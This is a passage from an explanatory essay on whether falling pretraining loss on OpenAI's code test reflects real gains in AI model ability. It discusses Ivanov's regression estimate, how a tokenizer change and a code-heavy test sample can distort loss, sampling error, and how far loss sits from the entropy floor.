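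The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era. At a fixed loss, ability rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%).

This calculation doesn't show that better prediction supplied the other 48%, because the 6.9 comes from all 19 models, while the 13.3 follows only the best ones at each date. The release date also stands in for everything that improved over time without lowering the loss. That includes reinforcement learning, but it could equally include worked solutions copied from stronger models or pretraining text that taught useful skills rarely needed in the test data.

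The two influences are also hard to separate with only nineteen models, because newer models tend to have better base models. The estimate changed more when Ivanov looked at models from a single laboratory, although 52% stayed within the margin of error. Ivanov says the figure may not apply to the leading closed models. It also comes from a period when developers could improve both pretraining and later training. If they had to keep the loss fixed, they would probably put more effort into later training, and ability might rise faster than this estimate suggests.

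Even so, in both the regression and Kaplan's pairs, models became considerably more capable without becoming better predictors. The models came from different companies and were measured in different ways.

### Problems with the measurement

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's loss chart may not correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it can split the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict.

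Suppose, for illustration, that the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 950. A model with a loss of 0.91 per old token has a total loss of 910 on the file. Another model with the same total would have a loss of 910/950, or 0.958, per new token. It would look worse by 0.048, more than the whole measured improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, although it predicts the file equally well. An uncorrected tokenizer change could therefore account for some of the flat stretch after GPT-4. It wouldn't affect the comparison of GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5, which all use the newer tokenizer. Ivanov avoided the problem by adjusting each loss for the tokenizer.

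OpenAI also acknowledges that its test sample is small. If the difference between two models' losses on a single token has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average difference over 100,000 tokens has a standard error of about 0.0016. Chance could then easily explain the 0.002 gap between o1 and o3, but not the 0.14 gap between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The real error is larger because tokens in the same file resemble one another, though it is hardly large enough to explain the 0.14 gap.

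Bias in the sample would be a more serious problem than chance. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely. The test contains only code, and developers have emphasized code more when training recent models. Raschka lists the share of code in the training text among the unglamorous choices that can still bring gains. A model trained on much more code would have a lower loss on OpenAI's test even if it had improved at nothing else.

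Ivanov's data provide a partial answer. They included three collections each of web text, code and miscellaneous material, all published after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and the 52% estimate hardly changed with the kind used. But this finding was about open-weight models, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI's loss on ordinary prose also began to fall seven times faster in 2026. Only OpenAI could settle that, by publishing the figures.

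The loss can also change for reasons unrelated to ability. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that assigns probability zero to every token containing the letter Z. A single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite, however capable it was otherwise. Kaplan's more realistic examples are changing how the training adjustments shrink towards the end of pretraining, adding other training objectives, and using a method that generates text without predicting it token by token. Any of these could raise the measured loss without making the model less capable after reinforcement learning. Loss comparisons are therefore most informative between models that the same company trained in similar ways.

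### Why loss and ability might rise and fall together

Even an accurate loss figure doesn't explain how loss relates to ability. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 equals 0.22 bits per token, about a million times the saving from the earlier example of a proof skill that matters on one token in ten million. OpenAI's test also consists of code, where such proofs hardly ever appear, so learning advanced mathematics can't have caused more than a negligible part of the fall.

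A more likely explanation is that improvements in network design, training text and computation made the models better at many things at once. Keeping track of definitions, following a long chain of conditions and noticing inconsistencies all help with both predicting code and doing mathematics. Developers then used rewards and millions of tokens of reasoning to turn these general abilities into proofs. If so, a lower loss on code is a useful sign of broad improvement, but lowering it by teaching a model the habits of particular programmers would do little to improve its mathematics.

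Loss may not be the best basis for forecasting test scores. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted scores directly from training compute in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, the logarithm of a model's accuracy followed a simple power law on several popular tests. Extending this curve to larger training runs gave better forecasts than earlier methods. But the approach works for models trained by one recipe, and it doesn't cover the effects of later reinforcement learning.

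Pachocki suggests that small reductions in loss will matter more as models approach the entropy floor. Branwen similarly argues that the last bits are the deepest. Nobody knows where the floor is for OpenAI's code. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the remaining gap if the floor were 0.60, but only 15% if it were 0.30.
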